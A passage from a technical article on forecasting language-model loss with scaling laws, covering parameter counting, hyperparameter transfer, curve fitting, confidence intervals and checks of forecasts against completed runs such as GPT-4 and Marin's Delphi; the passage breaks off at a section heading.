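Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to how parameters were counted. The embedding table makes up a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a large one. In the Chinchilla family, the table is as large as the rest of the model when the rest has about 10 million parameters. Leaving the table out of the count bends the relation between model size and compute in the range Kaplan and colleagues studied. When Pearce and Song fitted the best model size against compute in the simulation described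 earlier, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

Porian and colleagues attribute less of the discrepancy to counting than Pearce and Song do, partly because the two teams set out to explain different figures. Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit had an exponent of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues start from the raw one and get 0.72 when they tune the batch size but leave the other two errors in place.

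The faulty method's results fit a straight line with an R-squared of 0.999, slightly better than the corrected results did, because each error changed smoothly with model size. Smooth errors tilt the line without scattering the points around it, so a team cannot detect them from how well the line fits.

### Tuning the small runs

Poor tuning can also tilt the loss curve. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. If a team skips these steps, the losses of its smallest pilot runs will be too high, making its line too steep and its forecast too optimistic. Suppose that, under the invented law from the previous section, L = 1.7 + 1.5 x^(−0.15), the smallest run, at x = 1, ends 0.5 nats too high while the run at x = 1,000 matches the law exactly.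 Even if the team knows the floor exactly, a line through the two excess losses has an exponent of 0.19 instead of 0.15, and the predicted excess loss at x = 100,000 is about 17% too low.

Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, measured how much tuning it takes to see the law. They fitted the two-variable formula to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about their method, and reserved a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. At each size they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and warm-up length, and kept the best result for each amount of training data.

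No law was visible with 4 combinations per size, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters each gave a reasonable law for loss, though this does not contradict Pearce and Song, who were concerned with the best split. Letting the learning rate decay cut the law's squared error on the test model by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

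Good settings are rarer in small models than in large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, or nearly 0.3 nats per token if a token averages four characters. Four random draws have about a 28% chance of including at least one such combination. At 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1%, which raises the chance to about 73%. Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings really affect the loss, and this number fell towards one as the models grew.

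A team can search hundreds of settings on its smallest models with a tiny fraction of its total compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Teams commonly give every size the same small grid of settings, which is too little searching at the smallest sizes, where it matters most.

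These results are a reason to be more skeptical of reports that scaling laws fail in small models, but they are weaker evidence about very large models. The test model had only eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of runs and extrapolated them much further, the estimated floors varied widely.

### Carrying settings from small runs to large ones

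The team can't try 256 settings on the target run, so it has to work out good ones from its pilot runs. But the best learning rate for a small model is generally not the best for a large one. The team can either redefine the settings so that their best values stay the same as the model grows, or measure how those values change.

*Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, takes the first approach. A network's width is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. In a network set up the usual way, these numbers grow more during training the wider the network is, so a learning rate that suits a narrow model can be too high for a wide one. μP adjusts the scale of the initial weights and the size of the updates for width, so that the typical number in a layer, and the typical change in it, are about the same at every width. As *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) explains, the best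 learning rate, initial weight variance and learning-rate schedule then stay the same as the model widens. A team can tune a narrow model thoroughly and copy its settings to the target, a procedure that *Tensor Programs V* (2022) calls μTransfer.

The evidence for μTransfer is less complete than the theory suggests. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) notes that the original experiments tested it mostly on smaller models, and that only a large sweep of settings on a very large model could show whether the best learning rate still transfers. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports later findings that the transfer works mainly early in training, unless the team also adjusts weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. The first version of the method covered only changes in width, but a target run is usually also deeper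 and much longer than its pilots.

The second approach is to fit a scaling law to the settings themselves. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in models of 5 million to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each, and used the results to choose settings for models of up to 901 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek had earlier fitted similar rules based on compute instead of model size. For the models Porian and colleagues trained, the two sets of rules give batch sizes that differ by less than 60% but learning rates that differ by a factor of two or three. Such rules evidently depend on the rest of the training setup, and Porian and colleagues suspect that different weight decay explains the gap.

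Their search used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ used by each scaling experiment without learning-rate decay. They later worked out that searching with models of up to 57 million parameters would have led to similar settings with less than a tenth of the search's compute. They tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the ratio they later found, although a check of their tuning data suggested that the effect was small.

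Falling sensitivity to the settings helps with either approach. Lourie and colleagues tried several models of how the best settings change with scale, and the simplest, which assumes they don't change, was hard to beat. A target run may therefore tolerate moderately wrong settings.

### Over-training, new data and mixtures of experts

Many of the models people use are deliberately not compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers therefore train small models on far more tokens than this ratio, which is called over-training.

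Suppose a team trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants predict a loss of 1.92 nats, about 0.03 above the frontier at that compute. This prediction is rough, since none of their runs used more than about 500 billion tokens. A frontier run could match this loss with 40% of the training compute, but the model would have about 37 billion parameters and need 3.7 times as much compute per token to run. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model makes up for its extra training compute once it has processed about 13 trillion tokens. A developer with many users could easily exceed that and use less compute in total.

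An over-trained run lies above the frontier, but its loss can still be predictable. If every model in a family is, for example, a fifth of the best size for its budget, both terms of the excess loss still fall as C^(−ab/(a+b)), and the family follows a line parallel to the frontier. A forecast from compute-optimal pilots goes wrong when the target is over-trained. A team can avoid this error by over-training its pilots to the same degree, or by using the two-variable law with the planned N and D.

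The frontier depends on the recipe. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) ran an IsoFLOP sweep for diffusion models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, and used it to judge an existing model, LLaDA. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter. According to the sweep, the best split of its compute was 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, even that model would be over-trained. The sweep stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of LLaDA's compute, so this estimate relies on a long extrapolation.

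Changing the training data matters more, because it can change every constant in the law. The best split of compute between model size and data still seems fairly stable. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their sweep on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and on GitHub code, and found exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. DeepSeek found 0.578 on a third dataset and credited the data's higher quality, but Porian and colleagues got about 0.52 on the same data and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of it.

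The height of the line is much less robust. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code, about half its loss of 0.667 on ordinary web pages. If a test set went from one-tenth code to one-half, with web pages making up the rest, the average loss would fall by about a fifth with no change to the model. A team that keeps its test set but changes its training mixture avoids this problem, but its old pilot runs then used a different recipe from its new ones. Equal loss means equal capability only when the data is fixed, so Lourie and colleagues limit their method to experiments that keep it fixed.

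Even with a fixed data mixture, a longer training run can repeat text that a shorter one uses only once. About 1% of Chinchilla's training text came from Wikipedia, and its 1.4 trillion training tokens included that text 3.4 times on average. A pilot with the same proportions and 20 billion tokens would have covered only about 5% of it, with no repeats. Hoffmann and colleagues limit their conclusion about other datasets to training that does not repeat the data. A target run that has to repeat large parts of its data follows a different recipe from pilots without repetition.

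In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute therefore depends on the active parameters, which are the ones a given token uses, and not on the total. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using the total in C ≈ 6ND would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too much and would plot the run more than one power of ten too far to the right.

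If a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, its loss depends on both numbers. Neither can be used alone in a scaling law fitted to ordinary models, in which every parameter is active. Using 50 billion ignores what the inactive experts have learned, while using a trillion treats every expert as active for every token. A team can still plot loss against compute for a family of such models if it fits new constants and keeps the design fixed, including the number of experts and the share that is active. However, an advantage over ordinary models measured at small scale may not stay the same at the target's scale. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that adding experts helps less as models get larger, although Hoffmann and colleagues note that this study trained every model on the same number of tokens and may have underestimated the benefit.

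## Fitting the curve and estimating the forecast error

A team with a fixed recipe can turn pilot runs into a forecast as follows:

1. Write down the target run's compute, parameters, tokens and data.
2. Choose pilot budgets that are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale and cover as wide a range as the team can afford.
3. At each budget, tune the hyperparameters and the model size, and record the lowest loss. Repeat a few runs with new random seeds to measure the noise.
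4. Set the largest pilots aside.
5. Fit the floor E, the amplitude A and the exponent α to the remaining pilots.
6. Predict the losses of the pilots set aside. If the misses are much larger than the noise, or all in the same direction, look for a bend or a tuning fault before going on.
7. Refit the law to all the pilots and put the target's compute into L(C) = E + A · C^(−α).
8. Put an interval around the forecast, using both the scatter of the pilots and the misses from step 6.

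Zhao and Ren note that repeated seeds and held-out pilot runs show whether the curve can predict runs that were not used to fit it. Holding out a pilot from the middle of the range is a weaker check because it tests only interpolation. *M3* (2026), a study of a model trained on financial-market data, fitted a curve to 20 losses from five model sizes, leaving out each size in turn. Only two of the five fits, those without the smallest or the largest size, tested extrapolation.

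Most teams fit the curve with the method Hoffmann and colleagues used for their two-variable law. For each run, they take the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss. They then minimise the average Huber loss of these differences, a penalty that grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones. The usual threshold between small and large is 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss. A run that misses by 10% therefore counts about ten times as much as one that misses by 1%, whereas ordinary least squares would count it about a hundred times as much. This limits how far one failed run can shift the curve.

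### Why the error grows with distance

Suppose for now that the team knows the floor. It can subtract the floor from every loss and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the excess loss by least squares. Let u be the base-10 logarithm of compute, n the number of pilots, and s the typical scatter of the points around the line. The standard error of the fitted line at u is:

s × √(1/n + (u − ū)²/S)

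Here ū is the average u of the pilots, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The first term under the root comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the second from uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope shifts the forecast in proportion to the distance from ū, so it has no effect at the centre of the data.

Four pilot runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP give ū = 19.5 and S = 5. The last column uses an assumed s of 2% of the excess loss.

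| Forecast at | Extrapolation factor | Standard error | With s = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 0.84s | 1.7% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 1.64s | 3.3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 2.51s | 5.0% |

These figures are standard errors, and the 95% intervals are wider. If the team has to estimate s from the same four runs, it has only two more data points than fitted constants, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual two. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that interval would run from 19% below the forecast excess loss to 24% above it.

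The forecast is a weighted sum of the pilots' log losses, so errors in the runs with the largest weights affect it most. For a target at 10²⁵ FLOP, the weights are −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9, from the smallest pilot to the largest. If poor tuning leaves the smallest pilot's excess loss 1% too high, the forecast comes out about 1.4% too low. The same error makes the forecast about 0.3% too low in the second-smallest pilot and about 1.9% too high in the largest. Lourie and colleagues use these weights to decide how many hyperparameter settings to try at each scale. In their analysis, tuning error shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random settings tried and γ is the number of independent directions in which the settings affect the loss. A team would try the most settings where runs need little compute and the weight is large in magnitude, and could tolerate bigger errors near the centre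 of the range. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested this plan in practice.

The formula also shows how much extra pilot runs would reduce the error. A fifth run at 10²² FLOP would cut the standard error at 10²⁵ from 2.51s to 1.64s. With the same compute, the team could repeat the original four runs nine more times and cut it to 0.79s. Many small runs are therefore the better choice if the line is straight, but they cannot reveal a bend above 10²¹ FLOP.

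### When the floor is unknown

Real teams don't know the floor, and fitting it makes long forecasts far less certain. Take the invented law again, L = 1.7 + 1.5 x^(−0.15), with x in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP and the same four pilots. Suppose each measured loss varies by 0.02 nats, the figure Kaplan and colleagues gave for different random seeds. To a first approximation, the standard errors of the forecast are:

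| Forecast at | True excess loss | Error if the floor is known | Error if the floor is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.53 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.27 | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.101 |

Fitting the floor, rather than knowing it in advance, barely changes the forecast error at the largest pilot's compute. At 10,000 times that compute, it makes the error about eleven times larger, bringing it to three quarters of the excess loss the team is trying to predict. The fitted floor has a standard error of 0.18 nats.

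A curve with a lower floor and a smaller exponent is almost the same over the pilot range. The law L = 1.5 + 1.685 x^(−0.122) matches all four true pilot losses to within 0.015 nats, so runs this noisy could not rule it out. At 10²⁵ FLOP it predicts 1.74 nats, but the true loss is 1.83.

The same thing happened in the repeated fits by Lourie and colleagues, whose floors varied so widely. Each fit used 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves were close together near the data, then spread apart as each approached its own floor. Lourie and colleagues conclude that an estimate of the floor is unreliable until the loss has begun to level off.

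This can reverse a comparison between two recipes. Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers that rescale their internal numbers before each sub-layer (pre-norm) with Transformers that do it afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the range they tested. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger scale when they fitted a separate floor to each design, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared a floor. They favoured pre-norm, partly because it scaled better near the data, where the fits are most reliable, and partly because post-norm was harder to tune. A shared floor is a reasonable assumption if both designs could eventually predict the same text equally well, but the small runs can't confirm it.

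### Errors made by the fitting program

The best-known scaling law had a flaw in its fit for two years. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, the direct fit of the two-variable law. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a published scatter plot, reading each run's model size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. This gave 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01 nats. They dropped five outliers that had very little data for their model size and fitted the same formula to the rest.

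| Constant | Published fit, unrounded | Re-estimate | Standard error of the re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Their program averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the program stopped before reaching the minimum. Rounding added to the error. The paper printed b as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which alone raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

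Near the data, the published fit and the re-estimate predict almost the same loss. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both unrounded fits predict 2.53 nats. The re-estimate is 0.05 nats higher than the published fit for Chinchilla itself, and 0.08 nats higher for a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. For the trillion-parameter model, the published fit predicts a loss 0.10 nats above its own estimate of the floor, while the re-estimate predicts a loss 0.06 nats above its own.

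The fault also made the confidence interval far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for the best model size as 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* estimates that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had somewhat more than 400. The team calculated the interval with the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of runs from the original ones with replacement, refits the law, and repeats this many times to see how much the constants vary. The constants barely moved because the program stopped early on every refit. When the program continues until it reaches the minimum error, the 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, and the best ratio at 10²⁶ FLOP could be from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

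*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered the data from the figure independently and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap refit from the constants of the original fit, a common way to save time.

Even a program that works as intended can leave the forecast uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined the usual procedure, which runs a local search from each point on a grid and keeps the best result. The fitting problem has many local minima, and a local search cannot show whether a lower one exists elsewhere. On four published sets of training runs, the usual procedure ended with a fitting loss between 2% and 180% above the true minimum.

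Their own method does guarantee a near-optimal fit. They rewrite the law so that raising any constant never lowers a prediction. Given a range of values for each constant, which together form a box, the predictions at all the lowest values and all the highest values bound every prediction in the box. These bounds give a lower limit on the fitting loss inside it. The program discards any box whose lower limit exceeds the best loss found so far, splits the others, and continues until no remaining box could improve the fit by more than a chosen amount.

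Even with a guaranteed optimum, the forecast remains uncertain, because very different curves can fit almost equally well. In a synthetic example, two curves both had fitting losses within 1% of the optimum. At 300 times the compute of the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of about 75. On the four published sets, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for the most extreme curves that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returned. These differed by factors of 14 to 146. Such ranges include the worst cases without measuring how likely they are, and they are partly due to imperfect optimisation, but they are still a good reason not to report only one curve.

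### Choosing pilots that pin the curve down

Many teams train all their pilots at one ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20. If they then fit the two-variable law, they run into a problem that more runs at the same ratio will not cure. With D = kN, the law becomes:

L = E + A · N^(−a) + B · k^(−b) · N^(−b)

If a and b are equal, the two terms combine into (A + B · k^(−a)) · N^(−a), and the data can determine only the sum in the brackets. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and k is 20. The pairs A = 400, B = 400 and A = 200, B = 891 then give the same loss for every model trained at that ratio. For a model with 10 billion parameters, both give an excess loss of 0.56 nats. If that model is over-trained at 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts 0.48 nats and the second 0.38.

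Real exponents differ slightly, so the data do determine the constants, but very poorly. The condition number measures how strongly small errors in the data can move the fitted constants. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that it grows as 1/(a − b)². Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents differ by only 0.06.

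One experiment compared two designs for choosing training runs, using about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. The narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The wide design crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more. The narrow design fitted its own training runs better, with an R-squared of 0.985 against 0.953, but its typical error on held-out runs was about 50% larger. The wide design predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, although many of these comparisons reuse the same training runs. For held-out runs just beyond the narrow design's range of ratios, the wide design predicted better in only 72% of comparisons.

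The advantage is less certain for larger models. When Kricheli and colleagues repeated the test on ten public collections of training runs, the wider designs did better in only about half the comparisons. A team can still run pilots at a single ratio if the target will use the same one, because those runs determine the merged curve. A team that might change the ratio should vary it in the pilots. Kricheli and colleagues suggest two well-separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with half the runs at each. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, easily pass Kricheli and colleagues' test.

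The broadest evidence on how many pilots to use, and how large they should be, comes from Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected the training records of 485 published models from more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, and checked how well each predicted the largest model in its family. They recommend using at least five models. Pilots close to the target's size generally improve the forecast, but single runs can be so erratic that adding a larger model sometimes makes it worse. Several small models may then be more useful than one large one, which agrees with the least-squares calculation above.

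Choshen and colleagues also recommend fitting checkpoints from throughout training, not only the final losses. This departs from Hoffmann and colleagues' practice of matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, because intermediate checkpoints come from unfinished schedules. In the published families, however, the extra data improved the forecast more than the unfinished schedules harmed it, except at the start of training. For families such as OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the forecast error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. Checkpoints from one run share the same random variation, so a hundred of them don't count as a hundred independent pilots in the standard-error formula.

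A team with almost no budget can reuse part of a scaling law from another model family. Choshen and colleagues fixed the two constants in the parameter-count term at values from earlier work and fitted the rest to a single model's checkpoints. From a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. The same method failed for OPT, where the forecast for the 175-billion-parameter model from an 8.7-billion-parameter one was off by 37%.

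### A different formula

All these fits assume that the formula is right. In the two-variable law, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models, because the data term doesn't contain N. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1,000 models by measuring how much the loss fell each time the data grew by a factor of √2. For a model of fixed size, the fall followed a power law in D, but the constants changed with model size.

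Their alternative, called Farseer, lets them change:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) · D^(−A(N))

Each of the three functions of N has the form exp(p · N^q + r), so Farseer has nine constants, compared with five in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Li and colleagues fitted both laws to the same grid of runs and used them to predict the loss of six runs outside that grid. The average error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the older law. For the largest test model, with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's error was 0.47%.

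Li and colleagues could fit Farseer's nine constants because they had a dense grid of runs. A handful of pilot runs would be too few to fit that many reliably. Accuracy also depended on the size of the largest models in the fit. Farseer's error in predicting models with 6.4 billion parameters was 0.6% when the fit stopped at 1.9 billion and 0.06% when it extended to 5.4 billion. The older law was most accurate near the middle of the fitted sizes and less accurate towards either end. Adding runs does not reduce this kind of error, and a confidence interval that assumes the older law does not account for it.

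### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecast for a single new run needs a wider interval than the fitted curve does, because the run will also scatter around the curve. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that a bootstrap measures only how much the curve would move with a different sample of pilots and omits this scatter. In the least-squares formula, including the scatter adds 1 to the sum under the root, which raises the standard error from 0.84s to 1.30s at 10²¹ FLOP and from 2.51s to 2.70s at 10²⁵. With hundreds of pilots, the curve's error becomes tiny, but the error for one new run never falls below s.

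A bootstrap interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing the formula or the pilot runs. *M3* reports a 90% interval of 5.07 to 5.53 for its floor and 0.28 to 0.49 for its parameter exponent. These intervals are already wide, but they omit the variation between repeated runs because the study trained each configuration only once.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found that ordinary 95% least-squares intervals contained the true losses beyond the fitted range only 61% of the time in a simulation modelled on the Pythia models. The 61% is joint coverage, which normally requires every held-out loss to fall inside its interval, so some of the shortfall from 95% may come from applying a stricter test than the intervals were built for.

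Their remedy is conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from the law's errors on runs left out of the fit. Their 90% conformal intervals achieved 89.7% coverage in the same simulation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe the guarantee as free of assumptions about the distribution of errors, but it does require the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that nothing systematic separates them. *Practical Scaling Laws* therefore calibrates in the direction of the extrapolation, by fitting the law to runs below some cut-off in scale, predicting every run above it, and setting the interval's width from the spread of those errors.

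Past forecast errors are a better guide than the scatter around the fit, but few teams have enough of them. A 90% interval based on their size requires at least nine. A team with pilot runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP can measure its errors at 10 or 100 times the compute of the runs in the fit. It can't measure them at 10,000 times, so an interval for a target at 10²⁵ FLOP still depends on a judgement about how errors grow as the forecast extends further beyond the fitted runs.

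### What an error figure is worth

Developers usually report a forecast error as a percentage of total loss, which makes almost any forecast look good. On the invented curve at x = 100,000, the loss is 1.967 nats, of which 1.7 is the floor. An error of 0.2% is 0.004 nats, or about 1.5% of the excess loss. Since the excess loss falls as C^(−0.15), it takes about 10% more compute to reduce it by 1.5%. For small errors, the conversion is:

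fractional error in compute ≈ fractional error in loss × L / (α · (L − E))

Here the multiplier is 49. For a run whose loss is too high by the stated amount, the last column below gives the compute that a run on the curve would need to reach the same loss.

| Error in total loss | In nats | Share of excess loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 1.5% | 91% of the budget |
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 3.7% | 79% |
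| 1% | 0.020 | 7.4% | 62% |
| 4% | 0.079 | 29% | 18% |

The multiplier grows as the loss approaches the floor. At x = 1, where the loss is 3.2 nats, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to only about a 15% change in compute.

Choshen and colleagues found that the best error scaling laws typically achieved across published model families was about 4%. They consider this good enough for many purposes because they found no widely adopted model change that developers had justified with a smaller difference. They also note that retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. That is several times the variation Kaplan and colleagues reported, and a team with one carefully controlled recipe should be able to do better, as Li and colleagues did. An error of 4% would be serious for a budget decision, because on the invented curve a run that missed by that much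 would have wasted more than four fifths of its compute.

An error figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Choshen and colleagues tested a crude forecast, that the target would do no better than the best smaller model, and it missed by 18% on average. On the invented curve, the same forecast from the pilot at x = 1,000 would miss the target at x = 100,000 by 13%. A scaling law that missed that target by 4% would therefore be off by nearly a third of the improvement between the pilot and the target.

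The conversion into compute is only as accurate as the estimate of the floor. For the run with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, an error of 0.01 nats is about 10% of the excess loss under the published Chinchilla constants, and a frontier run could make up for it with roughly 1.8 times the compute. Under the re-estimated constants, the same error is about 16% of the excess loss, and the factor is roughly 2.4.

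## Loss forecasts compared with completed runs

The results of earlier forecasts are the best guide to how far off a long forecast can be. Only a few such forecasts exist, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

Researchers often fit a scaling law after every run has finished, with the largest run included. A close fit then shows that the formula can describe those runs, but it doesn't test a prediction. Fitting the curve to the smaller runs and comparing it with a larger, held-out run is a better test. However, researchers usually know the held-out loss while they are choosing the formula, so they can drop an awkward small run or try other formulas until the error is small. This needn't be dishonest, since there is often a good reason to exclude a bad run. A team that pre-registers its forecast can't adjust it to match the result, because it publishes the predicted loss before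 anyone knows the actual one, and outsiders can check both the number and the date.

### GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, and its technical report states that the forecast used no results from the run. The team fitted a power law with a floor, the formula in the first premise, to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The graph OpenAI published in March 2023 showed GPT-4's loss very close to the extrapolated curve.

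OpenAI measured the loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. This was a sensible choice because its filter for test passages had failed on GPT-3, but outsiders cannot measure any model's loss on the same text. The graph's compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's compute or the constants of the fit, and it called the forecast accurate without giving a percentage error.

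OpenAI says it made this forecast before it knew the result, but it published the forecast only afterwards. If that is true, the forecast is stronger evidence than an ordinary held-out run. However, OpenAI could have chosen not to publish the forecast if it had failed.

The forecast is remarkable because it extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000. At that distance, the invented team with four noisy pilots had a standard error equal to three quarters of the excess loss. OpenAI must have had more pilots, much less noisy ones, or some luck, and the published graph doesn't show which.

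### Held-out runs

In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues published a more detailed test with a shorter extrapolation. They used pilot runs totaling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 300 times as much. That model's training run had about 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the usual compute-optimal ratio. They measured the loss on C4, the public web collection that Hoffmann and colleagues also used, so other researchers can repeat the measurement. They also predicted the loss of a compute-optimal run with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens.

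Both forecasts were accurate. The forecast for the over-trained model is more useful, because developers over-train many of the models they release, and forecasting the loss of such a model requires extrapolating the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as the compute. But both targets were held-out runs in the team's own project. Their losses test the formula, but they don't show that the team would have chosen the same formula before seeing those losses.

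A held-out test is more convincing when it has many targets, since one accurate forecast could be luck. *Skaling* (2026) tests several laws on 112 of the most expensive runs in Li and colleagues' Farseer collection, after refitting each law to the cheaper runs. Its own formula, which links the effects of model size and data, had an average error of 0.60%. The average error of Hoffmann and colleagues' law was nearly four times as large, and its error was highest, at 3.47%, on runs near the best ratio of tokens to parameters. On those runs, a simple power law fitted separately at each ratio had an error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the new formula. This supports doing pilot runs at a single ratio if the target run will use the same one. However, the Farseer runs were already public when the researchers designed their formula, so the comparison may overstate its accuracy.

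The method has also worked outside language. In 2026, researchers working on particle-physics data predicted the losses of five held-out models with a mean error of 0.26%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the errors for text models, because the losses may lie at different distances from their floors.

### Delphi

The most thoroughly documented forecast comes from Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024 and that now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. Marin trains its models in public and publishes its code, data recipes and training logs. In May 2026 it released Delphi, a family of language models built to test whether small runs can predict a large one.

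Delphi's recipe determines all the settings for a run from its compute budget. According to Marin, every model uses the same Transformer design and the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The learning rate rises for the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%. The optimiser keeps each main weight matrix at its initial overall size, so weight decay can't shrink it and the team doesn't need to tune weight decay, a setting that also complicates μTransfer.

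The remaining settings follow a transfer rule related to μP, with a correction for the length of the run. The correction multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.73 for a run of 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the target run of 600 billion. Without this correction, a learning rate copied from the pilots would be several times too high by Delphi's rule.

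Marin pre-registered a loss forecast for a 10²³ FLOP training run, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it. The forecast was based on an IsoFLOP sweep of 81 pilot runs at seven budgets, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One of the largest pilots had 6.7 billion parameters and trained on only 7 billion tokens, while the target model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 24 times as many tokens as parameters.

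The extrapolation factor was about 300. It is 333 by the nominal budgets and 275 by the figures of Mlodozeniec and Frei, who put the largest pilot budget at 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This factor measures how far the forecast extrapolated, but it is a poor guide to how much compute the pilot runs used in total. If the 81 runs were spread evenly over the budgets, the dozen or so at the largest budget alone would have used about 4% of the target's compute.

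Marin's earlier work was much less predictable. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team launched its 32-billion-parameter model on spare processors with hastily chosen hyperparameters. The loss began to spike during training, and the team had to alter the network to finish the run. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists an earlier trial of μP for scaling laws, which the team decided was not worth using over its own rules of thumb. It also lists an attempt to predict the performance of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model from scaling laws, but gives no conclusion. A forecast like Delphi's needed a recipe that trains models of every size equally well, which took the team well over a year to develop.

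### How much Delphi's 0.2% proves

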